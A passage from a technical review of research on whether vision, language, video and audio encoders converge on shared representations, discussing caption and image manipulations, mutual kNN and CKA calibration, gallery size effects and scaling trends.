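A better design would remove the difficulty altogether. Each encoder could have its own label, the sum of four bits that are all in its own input, and the experimenter would vary how many of these four bits the two labels have in common. Both encoders could then reach perfect accuracy at every level of overlap, and the inputs would never change. If s of the four bits are common to both labels, the CKA of perfect outputs is (s/4)²:

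| Bits common to both labels | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA of perfect outputs | 1 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 |

Running this design twice would separate two kinds of unique information: information that only one task requires and information that only one input contains. In the first version, both inputs would still contain the bits that the labels do not share, so each encoder could represent bits used only in the other's label, though its own task would not require them. In the second, each of these bits would be present in only one input. Perfect outputs have the same CKA in both versions, so a difference in hidden-layer CKA would show whether encoders also keep shared content that their own task does not require. This matters for pretrained models because their tasks are broad and differ across modalities.

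The same data could also test whether shared content is enough for encoders to converge when their tasks differ. Both encoders would receive the same eight relevant bits, but each would learn its own set of labels, which weight those bits differently. With one label each, the outputs could be almost unrelated. With more labels, each encoder would have to represent more of the eight bits, and by Huh and colleagues' argument about the number of tasks, their hidden layers should become more alike. The experimenter would need to keep weight decay fixed and report the CKA values themselves, because a rank correlation could not distinguish a small rise from full convergence.

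## What happens when the information in real images, text and video is varied?

In synthetic data, an experimenter decides which bits the two inputs share. Researchers cannot control the content of a photograph and its caption so exactly, but they can change it in a known direction and see whether alignment changes too. The experiments below keep the pretrained encoders fixed, so the results show how alignment depends on the inputs used to measure it, not how training data shape an encoder.

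### Damaged captions and images

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues reused the 1,024 Wikipedia image-caption pairs and the models from Huh and colleagues' test. They randomly deleted a percentage of the characters in each caption and replaced a percentage of each image's pixels with random values that had the same mean and variance as the original image. As the percentage rose, the highest mutual kNN score between language models and DINOv2 fell. It also fell for four other families of vision models: ImageNet classifiers, masked autoencoders (which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image), CLIP, and CLIP with further training on ImageNet.

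Tjandrasuwita and colleagues call this percentage U, the letter they also use for the number of unique features in their synthetic task. But deleting characters from a caption removes content it shared with the photograph and adds no meaningful content. If only the photograph still identifies the apple, the information about the fruit changes from redundant to unique. If the photograph loses this information too, redundancy falls without any increase in unique information. The experiment shows that alignment falls when inputs lose shared content, but it doesn't test captions that keep their shared content and gain content of their own.

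The damage also produces inputs unlike those the models learned from, so alignment could fall because the encoders handle them badly, even where little information is missing. A language model has to break "grndmother" into unfamiliar pieces, although a person can read it easily. Some DINOv2 models divide images into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so replacing 5% of the pixels puts about ten noisy ones in a typical patch, although the picture stays easy to recognise.

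Comparing two language models on the same damaged captions would be a useful control. Both would receive identical information, so any fall in their alignment would have to come from how they process the text. A result from Koepke and colleagues suggests that this effect can be substantial. Pairs of language models had RSA scores of 0.92 to 0.99 on detailed generated captions of the Wikipedia images, but one pair from different model families scored 0.75 on the original captions, which are short and noisy.

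### More and less detailed captions

Summarising a description shortens it without leaving broken text. In 2024, Huh and colleagues used a language model to summarise the long photograph descriptions in the Densely Captioned Images dataset at several lengths. Average alignment between their vision and language models was higher for the more detailed captions. They described this as a preliminary test of whether the information in the inputs limits alignment.

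In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with newer models. They used DOCCI, a collection of photographs with long descriptions by human writers, and had a language model shorten each description to about 75%, 50%, 25% or 10% of its length. They instructed it to leave out visual details, not just use fewer words, and to add nothing. Mutual kNN fell as the descriptions became shorter, but the ranking of the model pairs stayed largely the same.

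The summariser worked only from the original description, so its summaries could not add information about the photograph. This makes summarising a cleaner way to reduce shared information than deleting characters. However, the reduction may be smaller than the percentages suggest. In the example Herbst and colleagues print, the original has about 180 words and the "10%" version has 35. The shorter version still mentions the teddy bear, its hat and bow, the dresser, a paddle and a cube game, but not the colour of the bear's paws or the wall behind it.

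Factors other than length also matter. Herbst and colleagues found mutual kNN scores above 0.3 between separately trained encoders on both DOCCI and COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with short human captions. On the Wikipedia pairs, the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B scored only 0.143. The images and some of the models differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but a short caption describing what is visible plausibly shares more information with the photograph than an equally short encyclopedia caption does.

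The level of detail in captions may also affect how much of each representation aligns with the other. Herbst and colleagues kept only the directions along which each representation varied most. On the Wikipedia pairs, directions containing 40% of the variance were enough to preserve the alignment of most models, but on DOCCI they had to keep a larger share. This would be expected if detailed captions let the encoders' representations match on more features of a scene, although the two collections also differ in other ways.

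Koepke and colleagues tested generated captions of up to 500 words and found that the gain in alignment from longer captions levelled off after 100 to 250 words. Longer captions also give the language model more tokens to average over, which could make its representation more stable even if they added no information. A test closer to the synthetic experiment would keep the length fixed and replace some visual details with things the photograph cannot show, such as who owned the teddy bear.

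### More frames and more captions

With video, researchers can vary the information in both the visual input and the text. Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Reflections*, used 1,024 ten-second clips from VATEX, a collection in which each clip has ten English captions of about 15 words, each written by a different person. They gave the vision encoder between one frame and several dozen, and joined between one and ten captions into one text for the language model Gemma 2. For an image encoder such as DINOv2, they averaged the frame representations. VideoMAEv2, which learned from video without any text, processed the frames as clips.

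Both kinds of addition raised mutual kNN, and a simple formula fits the results closely:

score = S∞ − C_f × n_f^(−α) − C_c × n_c^(−β)

Here n_f is the number of frames and n_c the number of captions. S∞ is the score the formula approaches with unlimited frames and captions. C_f and C_c are the losses from having only one frame or one caption, and α and β determine how quickly these losses shrink. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the formula explains.

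| Vision encoder | S∞ | C_f | α | C_c | β | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (giant) | 0.365 | 0.046 | 1.762 | 0.132 | 1.400 | 0.996 |
| VideoMAEv2 (huge) | 0.410 | 0.146 | 0.748 | 0.128 | 1.302 | 0.979 |

With these values, the formula gives the following scores:

| Frames | Captions | DINOv2 | VideoMAEv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
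| 16 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

Ten captions help VideoMAEv2 and DINOv2 by about the same amount, but extra frames help VideoMAEv2 about three times as much as DINOv2. Zhu and colleagues conclude that VideoMAEv2 makes better use of information about time. Part of its gain could simply reflect that a single frame is an unusual input for a model built to process clips.

Zhu and colleagues report that using ten captions instead of one improves alignment by 60% on average. The 60% comes from the slope of the line they fitted across model pairs, y = 1.6x − 0.018, where x is the score with one caption and y the score with ten. Because the line also subtracts a constant, the gain it gives is smaller than 60%. On this line, a pair that scores 0.20 with one caption scores 0.30 with ten, a gain of about 50%.

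S∞ is less reliable than the close fit suggests. On a second video collection, PVD, the formula gives the smallest VideoMAEv2 model a limit of 0.41, but predicts a score of 0.23 at 80 frames and ten captions. By the same formula, the model would need more than 10¹⁸ frames to come within 0.01 of the limit. The formula fits the measured range well but cannot establish how aligned two encoders would be if their inputs were missing nothing.

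PVD also allows a test in which the text changes but gains no information. Each video has one detailed caption, and Zhu and colleagues told a language model to turn it into ten short ones using only details from the original. For every vision model they plotted, three of these short captions gave higher alignment than the detailed caption, and for most models the gain levelled off at around six. The short captions cannot contain more information about the video than their source, so the improvement must come from the form of the text. In one published example, about cooking, all ten short captions mention the burger, compared with four of the six sentences in the original. Repetition may give the main subject more weight in the averaged representation. The same could be true of the ten human captions in VATEX, so the gain there does not measure shared information alone.

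### The order of events

Zhu and colleagues also varied the order of events in captions. They used 512 videos whose captions list several events, and a second version of each caption that describes the same events in a different order. When they looked up each caption's neighbours using the reordered version, alignment fell only slightly, though it fell more for the vision models that had started out better aligned.

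A simpler test used 180 synthetic clips in which one coloured shape appears before or after another. Each clip is closely related to three others, and many pairs of models agreed almost perfectly on which three with k = 3, but much less with k = 1 or 2. The language models typically placed a sentence such as "a red circle appears after a blue circle" closest to "a blue circle appears after a red circle", which has the same words but the opposite meaning. The video and the caption share information about the order of events, but this contributes little to alignment unless both encoders make it prominent.

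### Why combining captions helps

Five people who describe one photograph mention different things in different words. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treats the representation of each caption as the sum of two parts: the average representation of all captions that people might write for that scene, and a deviation specific to this caption. If the deviations are unrelated to one another and to the image, averaging m captions leaves the first part unchanged and divides the variance of the second by m. The CKA between the image and the averaged captions is then

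CKA = CKA* × A(m), with A(m) = ‖B‖ / ‖B + W/m‖

where B is the covariance of the scene averages, W is the average covariance of the deviations, and ‖·‖ is the same norm as in CKA. CKA* is the alignment that remains when the deviations have averaged out. For video, where different frames of a clip also vary, a similar factor applies to the visual side.

Suppose a text encoder represents four features of the scene and four features specific to the caption, all independent and with variance 1. With one caption, A = √4/√8 = 0.71, so the caption-specific features reduce alignment by 29%. With five captions, the variance of each caption-specific feature falls to 0.2 and A rises to 0.98.

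Kutlu measured the effect with the largest DINOv2 model and 16 language models, on 3,200 COCO images with five captions each and 5,000 clips from the video collection MSR-VTT with 20 captions each. The table gives the range of CKA scores for the 11 language models outside the BLOOM family, whose scores were lower:

| Data | One caption | All captions averaged | CKA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.273–0.517 | 0.546–0.623 | 0.638–0.672 |
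| MSR-VTT | 0.098–0.268 | 0.384–0.516 | 0.444–0.560 |

For MSR-VTT, the second column also averages four sets of frames, but almost all of the loss came from the text. The factor A was between 0.20 and 0.58 for a single caption, compared with 0.82 to 0.91 for a single set of frames.

The model's predictions were close to the observed alignment where Kutlu could check them. Using only two captions per MSR-VTT clip, Kutlu predicted the alignment for averages of 6, 12 and 18 other captions of the same clips, with a mean absolute error of at most 0.004. On COCO, where the predictions and observations came from different images, the errors were 0.009 to 0.014 and too uncertain to pass Kutlu's preset test. An older formula from psychology, which assumes that the deviations vary in the same directions as the scene averages, underestimated the MSR-VTT scores by about 0.01. Caption-specific content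 therefore seems to vary partly in different directions from the scene averages.

Some encoders are much more sensitive to this content than others. With single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters aligned better with DINOv2 than any of the language models with about 7 billion parameters. On MSR-VTT, its score was 0.097 higher than the best of theirs. After the correction, it scored 0.516, behind two of the three large models, which scored 0.546 and 0.524. It had scored highest before the correction because it represented different captions of a clip more consistently, with an A of 0.58 against 0.35 for the best large model.

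This is the most direct evidence from pretrained models that unique content lowers alignment, because the images and encoders stay the same while the caption-specific part shrinks. That part includes both an annotator's wording and the choice of what to mention. Averaging cancels the wording but also covers more of the scene, so the experiment both reduces unique content and adds shared content. CKA* also does not remove all unique content. If no annotator mentions the lighting, it remains unique to the photograph and can keep CKA* below 1.

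In *Many-to-Many, Yet Convergent*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) also applied averaging to images. They generated five images for each of 1,000 COCO captions and averaged the images' DINOv2 representations. Averaging more images raised alignment with the caption, just as averaging more captions of one photograph raised alignment with the photograph. The generated images share what the caption specifies but differ in much of what it leaves open, such as the colour of an apple, so averaging them should reduce content unique to the images. Balestriero and LeCun, who treat the frames of a video clip as several observations of one scene, likewise report that averaging the frames improves alignment.

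He et al. measured alignment by how well a linear regression predicts one encoder's representations from the other's. Averaging makes the prediction target less noisy, which can raise this score even if the predictor has not improved. The regression can also stretch the space in any linear way, so a high score does not show that the two encoders place items at the same relative distances.

They also tested whether better-matched pairs align more closely. When two images were generated for the same text, the one that human raters preferred was easier to predict from the text, and the text was easier to predict from it. The same was true of COCO captions that CLIP scored as closer to their photograph. Better matches probably share more content, but raters may also prefer an image because it has fewer visual defects, so their preference is only a rough guide to shared information.

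### Many captions or images as separate items

Additional captions can also lower the measured alignment if they enter the gallery as separate items. Koepke and colleagues used CycleReward, a dataset with 11 generated captions for each photograph and 12 generated images for each text prompt. They started with one-to-one pairs and added the remaining captions or images step by step, using DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA. The table gives the first and last mutual kNN scores, and the range of the other two scores over all steps:

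| What they added | Mutual kNN, k = 10 | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images for each prompt | 0.119 to 0.012 | 0.63–0.66 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Captions for each photograph | 0.110 to 0.008 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.37–0.40 |

Mutual kNN falls by about 90%, while CKA and RSA hardly change. The reason is easiest to see with 12 images per prompt, where each image has 11 others made from the same prompt. If the vision encoder places these closest to it, they fill all ten neighbour positions. The 12 images all have the same text, and Koepke and colleagues exclude copies of an item's own text from its neighbours, so the ten nearest texts all come from other prompts. The two neighbour sets then don't overlap, and mutual kNN is 0 even if both encoders arrange the prompts in exactly the same way.

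Koepke and colleagues therefore tried a score that compares all items within a fixed similarity of the query, however many there are, and treats items from the same source as one. This score stayed stable as they added captions and images. They conclude that the fall in ordinary mutual kNN reflects a limitation of mutual kNN and is not evidence that the encoders agree less.

The problem also arises in natural data. In the full Wikipedia collection, 7.1% of captions accompany more than one image, and 24.6% of images have more than one caption. Koepke and colleagues selected 4,975 captions with five images each, and the same number of images with five captions each. In both cases, mutual kNN fell as they increased the number of matches per caption or image from one to five.

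Adding items to the gallery does not change what a given photograph and caption have in common, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether shared information limits alignment. But it shows that a low mutual kNN score on a many-to-many collection does not necessarily mean that the encoders organise the data differently. It also explains why the results of He and colleagues seem to conflict with these. They merged each photograph's captions into one representation, which left a single match for each item.

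### Images on which vision models agree

In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) selected images from the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs instead of changing the data. They used four large vision models: a masked autoencoder, DINOv2, CLIP, and CLIP with further training on ImageNet. They scaled the four sets of representations to the same overall size, then rotated them to match a common average as closely as possible. An image's dispersion is the average distance between its four rotated representations and its position in the common average. Low dispersion means the four models represent the image similarly.

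They then compared low-dispersion images, high-dispersion images and a random selection. They measured alignment with CKNNA (k = 10), the version of CKA restricted to nearest neighbours that Huh and colleagues had tried. For all four vision models, alignment with language models was highest on the low-dispersion images, in some cases about twice as high as on the others. Selecting images by the main pattern of disagreement among the models, instead of by the average distance, gave similar results.

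A less extreme selection had the same effect. When Hosseini and colleagues removed the quarter of images with the highest dispersion, alignment with each of the 12 language models rose above its level for the full set. Alignment fell when they removed the quarter with the lowest dispersion.

Dispersion is only partly a property of the image. Hosseini and colleagues computed it from three of the vision models and tested whether it predicted how far the fourth would deviate from their average. The correlations ranged from 0.21 for DINOv2 to 0.43 for CLIP, so dispersion explained about 4% to 18% of the variation in the fourth model's deviations. Two of the four models learned from images paired with text, so selecting images on which they agree with the others may favour content that people tend to write about.

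Choosing a subset also changes the gallery, so alignment could be higher because the low-dispersion set happens to contain groups that are easier to tell apart. Keeping all 1,024 images in the gallery and varying only the images whose neighbours count towards the score would remove this effect.

An image on which vision models agree may have one clear subject that its caption is likely to name, and then the result would reflect shared information. The image may also just be easier for any vision model to represent, whatever its caption contains. Hosseini and colleagues do not establish what the low-dispersion images have in common. Human ratings of how much of each image its caption covers would help to distinguish the two explanations, because researchers could then compare high- and low-dispersion images with equal caption coverage.

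## Does alignment across modalities grow with scale?

The experiments on captions, frames and images varied the inputs to fixed encoders. Studies of scale instead compare encoders on a fixed set of image–caption pairs to test whether larger or better ones align more closely. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that they will.

Huh and colleagues tested this in 2024 on their 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. They rated each language model by the average number of bits it needs to encode one byte of web text, which is lower for models that predict the text better. Alignment with vision models, measured by mutual kNN with k = 10, rose roughly linearly as the language models improved, and better vision models also aligned more closely with the language models. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, had the highest scores, but they fell after further training to classify ImageNet photographs.

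The alignment scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues asked whether the gap is noise or a major difference between the encoders, and left the question open.

It was also unclear which property of the better models raised the score. Better language models tend to be larger, with more layers and more dimensions in each representation. Gröger and colleagues showed that adding layers or dimensions can raise a similarity score even when two networks have nothing in common.

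### Chance similarity in wide and deep networks

Suppose two encoders are unrelated, and each represents an item by d uncorrelated features with variance 1. With unlimited items, every covariance between a feature of one encoder and a feature of the other would be 0. With n items, each covariance misses 0 by a random amount, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). There are d² such covariances, so the numerator of CKA is about d²/n. In the denominator, each encoder has d variances of 1, and chance covariances among its own features add about d²/n. For unrelated encoders, therefore,

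CKA ≈ (d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d / (n + d)

When d is much smaller than n, this is close to d/n, the baseline that Gröger and colleagues derive. They repeated the Wikipedia test on 204 pairs of vision and language models, whose representations had between 0.19 and 8 dimensions per item. Under the full formula, two unrelated encoders would score about 0.16 at the low end of this range and 0.89 at the high end. Real features are correlated with one another, which lowers these scores but doesn't remove the problem.

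Width also inflates the score of encoders that share something. If each feature has a counterpart in the other encoder and the true CKA is c, the measured value is about (c + d/n) / (1 + d/n), where d is the encoders' width and n is the number of items. A true CKA of 0.25 would be measured as 0.37 in the narrowest case and 0.92 in the widest. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of items, the measured value in this model approaches 1 as the encoders become wider, whatever the true value is.

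Mutual kNN avoids this problem because its chance score, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width. In the Wikipedia test, that score is 0.0098 for every pair of models.

Depth matters because deeper networks have more pairs of layers to search for the best match. This effect grows slowly. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 384 would be about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 960 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers have similar representations, so the real increase should be even smaller. But the two effects combine, because a search over layers can pick out the ones where chance similarity is greatest.

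### Calibration by shuffling the pairs

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each photograph has a random partner, then repeat the whole search for the best pair of layers. Every layer uses the same shuffle. Repeating this several hundred times shows which scores the search produces when the pairing has no meaning. They take roughly the 95th percentile of these scores as a threshold c and rescale the real score s:

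calibrated score = (s − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if s is below c

Perfect agreement still scores 1, and any score typical of random pairs becomes 0. For mutual kNN, the threshold is slightly above 0.01, so a score of 0.16 falls to about 0.15. For CKA, the threshold can be much higher and differs between models.

Gröger and colleagues then measured how closely each score follows the ranking of the language models by quality:

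| Score | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They also tried a version of CKA that gives most weight to items close together. This measure depends on how close the items are, not just on which items are neighbours, and it showed no alignment after calibration. They therefore proposed a narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between items.

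The mutual kNN result is strong because calibration barely changes the scores. The CKA result is harder to interpret because the correlation, though weaker at 0.45, is still positive, and the size of the drop depends on what calibration subtracts.

### Can calibration erase a real trend?

Suppose a small language model has a CKA of 0.50 with a vision model and a threshold of 0.30. Its calibrated score is (0.50 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.29. A larger language model has a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.45, so its calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45) = 0.27. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls because the threshold rises more than the raw score does.

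Shi and colleagues argue that this happens in practice. They show that the average CKA after shuffling is √(P₁P₂)/(n − 1), where P₁ and P₂ are the effective dimensions of the two representations, roughly the number of directions along which the items vary substantially. Effective dimension varies by layer, so chance similarity does too. In a search over layers, the threshold depends on the pair with the highest chance similarity, which may not be the pair that matches best. If the best match is between two middle layers with a chance CKA of 0.10, but another pair reaches 0.45 by chance, calibration subtracts about 0.45 from the best match's score. This guards against mistaking chance for similarity, but it poorly estimates how much similarity exceeds chance.

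They measured the trend in four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and the best CKA over all layers, averaged over vision models:

| Family | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
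| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted in Pythia because its raw CKA rose by 0.024 with each doubling of size, while the threshold rose by only 0.006. In the other three families, the chance level rose at least as fast as the raw score. When Shi and colleagues calibrated CKA at fixed layers in the middle or at the end of the networks, the trend kept its direction in all four families.

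This evidence also has weaknesses. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for a statistically reliable trend. On LLaMA-1, Shi and colleagues also calibrated each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum. They had predicted that the trend would keep its direction, but it reversed to −0.88, so the order of these two steps cannot be the whole explanation. Their BLOOMZ test showed that the fixed-layer result also depends on how they prepared the representations.

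Shi and colleagues conclude that convergence of the overall arrangement remains an open question, which seems right. Width alone can raise raw CKA, so a rise is weak evidence for convergence. A flat calibrated CKA is also weak evidence against convergence, because the threshold can rise faster than the similarity it is meant to correct.

### Spanning trees and distances

Unlike CKA, mutual kNN compares only close items and ignores the size of the distances. A trend that appears in only one of the two scores could come from either difference. To separate them, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used the overlap of minimum spanning trees. These trees connect all the items, but the score counts only the links that two trees share, regardless of the links' lengths.

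After calibration, tree overlap was above chance for all of the same 204 pairs of models, and it generally rose with model size. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to a global structure.

The tree-overlap score is less global than it appears because it depends mostly on nearest neighbours. If no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. If such a link were missing, adding it would create a loop, and removing a longer link from that loop would give a shorter tree. Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 85% of each tree and most of the links that two trees share. This helps explain why tree overlap and mutual kNN rank the 204 pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

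The remaining links join separate groups of neighbours, so they could show agreement on a larger scale. Shi and colleagues found that these links overlapped more than expected by chance in 93% of image–text pairs at middle layers and in all pairs at the last layer. For the BLOOMZ models, however, they could not establish that this overlap grows with model size (rank correlation 0.57, p = 0.23). Image and text encoders therefore seem to agree on some structure beyond nearest neighbours, but it is unknown whether larger models agree on more of it.

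You and colleagues also tested agreement on distances. They kept the same shared neighbours and tree links but gave each a weight that falls as its lengths in the two encoders diverge:

weight = exp(−|log(a/b)| / τ)

Here a and b are the two lengths, each divided by the 90th percentile of all distances in its encoder, and a smaller τ is stricter. The table shows the weight of a link that is 10% longer in one encoder, and how much of the original calibrated score remained on average:

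| τ | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A lower score is unavoidable because no weight exceeds 1, but the increase with model size also weakened as τ fell, for both neighbours and trees. You et al. infer that encoders converge much more on which items belong together than on how far apart they are.

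The figures also suggest that a shared neighbour's distance is fairly similar in the two encoders. At τ = 1, the score falls by about 15%, which corresponds to a typical difference in distance of roughly 17%. Some of this agreement may be automatic, because near neighbours in any encoder are likely to be a similar fraction of the typical distance apart. At τ = 0.01, a shared neighbour adds little to the score unless its two distances match to within a few per cent. Few do, so the score is noisier, and noise alone could weaken a trend.

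### Larger galleries

All these comparisons use about a thousand items, so ten neighbours are about 1% of the gallery. Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger galleries. Mutual kNN between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 with the original gallery to 0.008 with a gallery of 15 million captioned web images at k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. When k was set to 1% of the gallery size (k = n/100), the score stayed stable as the gallery grew.

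A score of 0.008 means about one shared neighbour for every 12 or 13 queries. Chance agreement is tiny in such a large gallery, so this is still some 12,000 times the chance level. Koepke and colleagues reply that a large multiple of chance shows only partial agreement, since identical representations would agree at every level of detail. Some of the remaining agreement is also trivial, because in their examples from the larger galleries, most matching nearest neighbours were near-duplicates of the query, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

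The fall is probably not specific to one set-up. It also occurred when the best layers were chosen again at each gallery size, and with larger versions of both models, other vision encoders (including CLIP) and language models from other families.

The most informative check compares encoders of the same modality. In galleries of up to a million Wikipedia items, two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the single nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of queries, and two sizes of DINOv2 for 35% to 45%. These are high baselines, because the models in each pair come from the same family. DINOv2 and CLIP, which differ in training method, agreed less. But as the gallery grew, no same-modality score fell by more than about half, while the image–text score at k = 1 fell by a factor of about 50.

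In the gallery of a million Wikipedia pairs, better language models also no longer aligned more closely with DINOv2 at k = 10, but the trend returned at k = n/100. Koepke and colleagues therefore interpret the 2024 result as evidence of coarse agreement, such as grouping cars with cars, rather than convergence to one representation. They make the same point about the Aristotelian hypothesis. The neighbourhoods that Gröger and colleagues call local contain 1% of the gallery, so agreement about them is local compared with CKA but coarse compared with the differences between individual photographs.

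Shi and colleagues object that a fixed k tests agreement on finer detail as the gallery grows, and they attribute the fall in scores at least partly to this change. In their own test on everyday photographs from COCO, the median image–text score at k = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the gallery grew from 256 to 16,384 images.

This objection corrects a possible misreading of the falling score, but it does not explain the fall away. The test becomes finer for every pair of encoders, yet some pairs lose far more overlap than others. Shi and colleagues report how steeply the score falls with gallery size, which gives these changes for each doubling of the gallery:

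| Encoders compared | Median change in mutual kNN per doubling |
|---|---|
| Two Pythia models with different random starting values | −1% |
| Two vision models | −14% |
| A vision model and a language model | −33% |
| Unrelated representations | −50% |

If two encoders agreed equally well at every level of detail, a finer test would not lower their score. The Pythia models come close to this, but image and text encoders do not. Their falling score reflects a real disagreement about fine detail, as Koepke and colleagues maintain. It does not show that the coarse agreement was an illusion, and they don't claim that it was. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much agreement "convergence" should require.

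The evidence for coarse agreement between images and text is strong. This agreement exceeds chance in all 204 pairs of models, remains stable as the gallery grows if k grows too, and increases with language-model quality among the models in the 2024 study. Fine agreement is weak in every image–text pair tested, and Koepke and colleagues found no sign that it increases with language-model quality. Their test might have missed a small increase, because scores this close to zero leave little room for differences between models.

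### Audio and video

Koepke and colleagues repeated the gallery test with a video encoder, VideoMAEv2, and an audio encoder, Dasheng, using the language model Gemma 2 and up to 100,000 captioned clips of each kind. Alignment again fell at small fixed k and stayed stable at k = n/100.

The trend with language-model quality was much weaker for video and audio than for images, even at the coarse scale. With about a thousand clips, alignment rose slightly for video and stayed flat for audio. Koepke and colleagues suggest that the audio captions may be too terse for a better language model to make a difference. They tested fewer models than for images, so they could also have missed a weak trend.

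Results for video depend on the encoder. Gröger et al. compared four sizes of VideoMAE with the language models from their image test. Calibrated mutual kNN rose clearly with language-model quality for the two larger video encoders but not for the two smaller ones, which suggests that a weak encoder on one side can hide improvement on the other. Calibrated CKA showed no trend. You et al. found neighbour and tree overlap above chance in all 143 of their video–text pairs, and here too the increase with model size flattened as they required closer agreement on distances.

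### Newer language models

If alignment rises in a straight line with language ability, as the 2024 trend suggests, newer and better language models should lie further along that line. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models, 19 from the original study and 36 more recent ones, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They used the original Wikipedia pairs with k = 10 and four sizes of DINOv2.

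For each of six benchmarks, they used the 19 older models to fit a line predicting alignment from benchmark performance, then checked how well it predicted the alignment of the recent models. They measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than giving every recent model the group's average alignment, and negative for worse predictions.

| Benchmark | Ability tested | R², older models | R², recent models |
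|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic problems | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend of better-performing language models aligning more closely with DINOv2 continues up to a point on the two benchmarks closest to what these models learn in pretraining. It fails on the other four, where recent models that outperform the best older one are not better aligned.

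One possible explanation is that many recent models were trained further to follow instructions or to reason, which might move their representations away from those of vision models. Koepke and colleagues therefore took a somewhat larger set of models and analysed those with and without such training separately. R² was negative for both groups on all six benchmarks. The choice of score does not explain the failure either. With calibrated RSA and CKA, R² for the recent models was negative on every benchmark, including Wikitext and HellaSwag, and smoothed curves through all 55 models levelled off.

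R² can be negative even if alignment is still rising, for instance if the recent models rise in parallel to the old line but lie well below it. The smoothed curves are better evidence of a plateau because they don't assume a straight line. For GSM8K, the line explained only a third of the variation among the older models, so its failure on newer ones means little. The ARC line fit the older models much better, so its failure on newer ones is more informative.

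The test also improves only the language models. The vision encoder is still DINOv2, from 2023, and keeping it fixed may limit how far any language model can align with it. The plateau appears with all four sizes of DINOv2, but they share a training method and training data. Koepke and colleagues leave the joint scaling of vision and language models to future work. Newer vision and language models could therefore still be converging with each other, despite the plateau against DINOv2.

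### Captions as a possible limit

The short captions could produce the same plateau. The original scaling result, its calibrated versions and the test of 55 language models all use short Wikipedia captions. Once language models represent nearly everything a caption shares with its photograph, further improvement would no longer raise alignment on these captions, even if the models' representations of scenes described in more detail were still becoming more similar.

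Koepke and colleagues come closest to testing this. They had a Gemini model write new descriptions of the million Wikipedia images, averaging 478 words, and repeated the gallery test. Scores were higher at every gallery size but still fell as the gallery grew, so terse captions are not the main cause of the fall. But the new descriptions differ from the originals in length and style as well as content, and the test did not vary the quality of the language model.

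None of these studies varies scale while also directly varying how much information the modalities share. If the captions caused the plateau, richer captions should raise the level at which it begins and help strong language models more than weak ones. If the encoders caused it, richer captions might raise all the scores without making alignment grow with scale again.

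## Is the remaining gap missing information or different organisation?

Image and text encoders partly agree on coarse groupings, but their agreement almost disappears among the closest neighbours in a large gallery. One explanation is that captions leave out much of what photographs show, so a text encoder never receives it. Another is that both encoders represent the same content but arrange it differently. For example, both might represent the colour and variety of every apple, while the image encoder separates apples mainly by colour and the text encoder mainly by variety.

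An alignment score alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Suppose that two encoders share four features and each has four more that the other lacks, all independent and with variance 1. Then suppose instead that both represent the same eight features, but the image encoder gives four of them a variance of 1 and the others 0.27, and the text encoder does the reverse. The table compares these two cases:

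| | Missing information | Different organisation |
|---|---|---|
| CKA between the image and text encoders | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CKA between two such image encoders | 1 | 1 |
| Image features that a linear map can recover from the text representation | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| CKA once captions include all the visual features | 0.82 | 0.5 |

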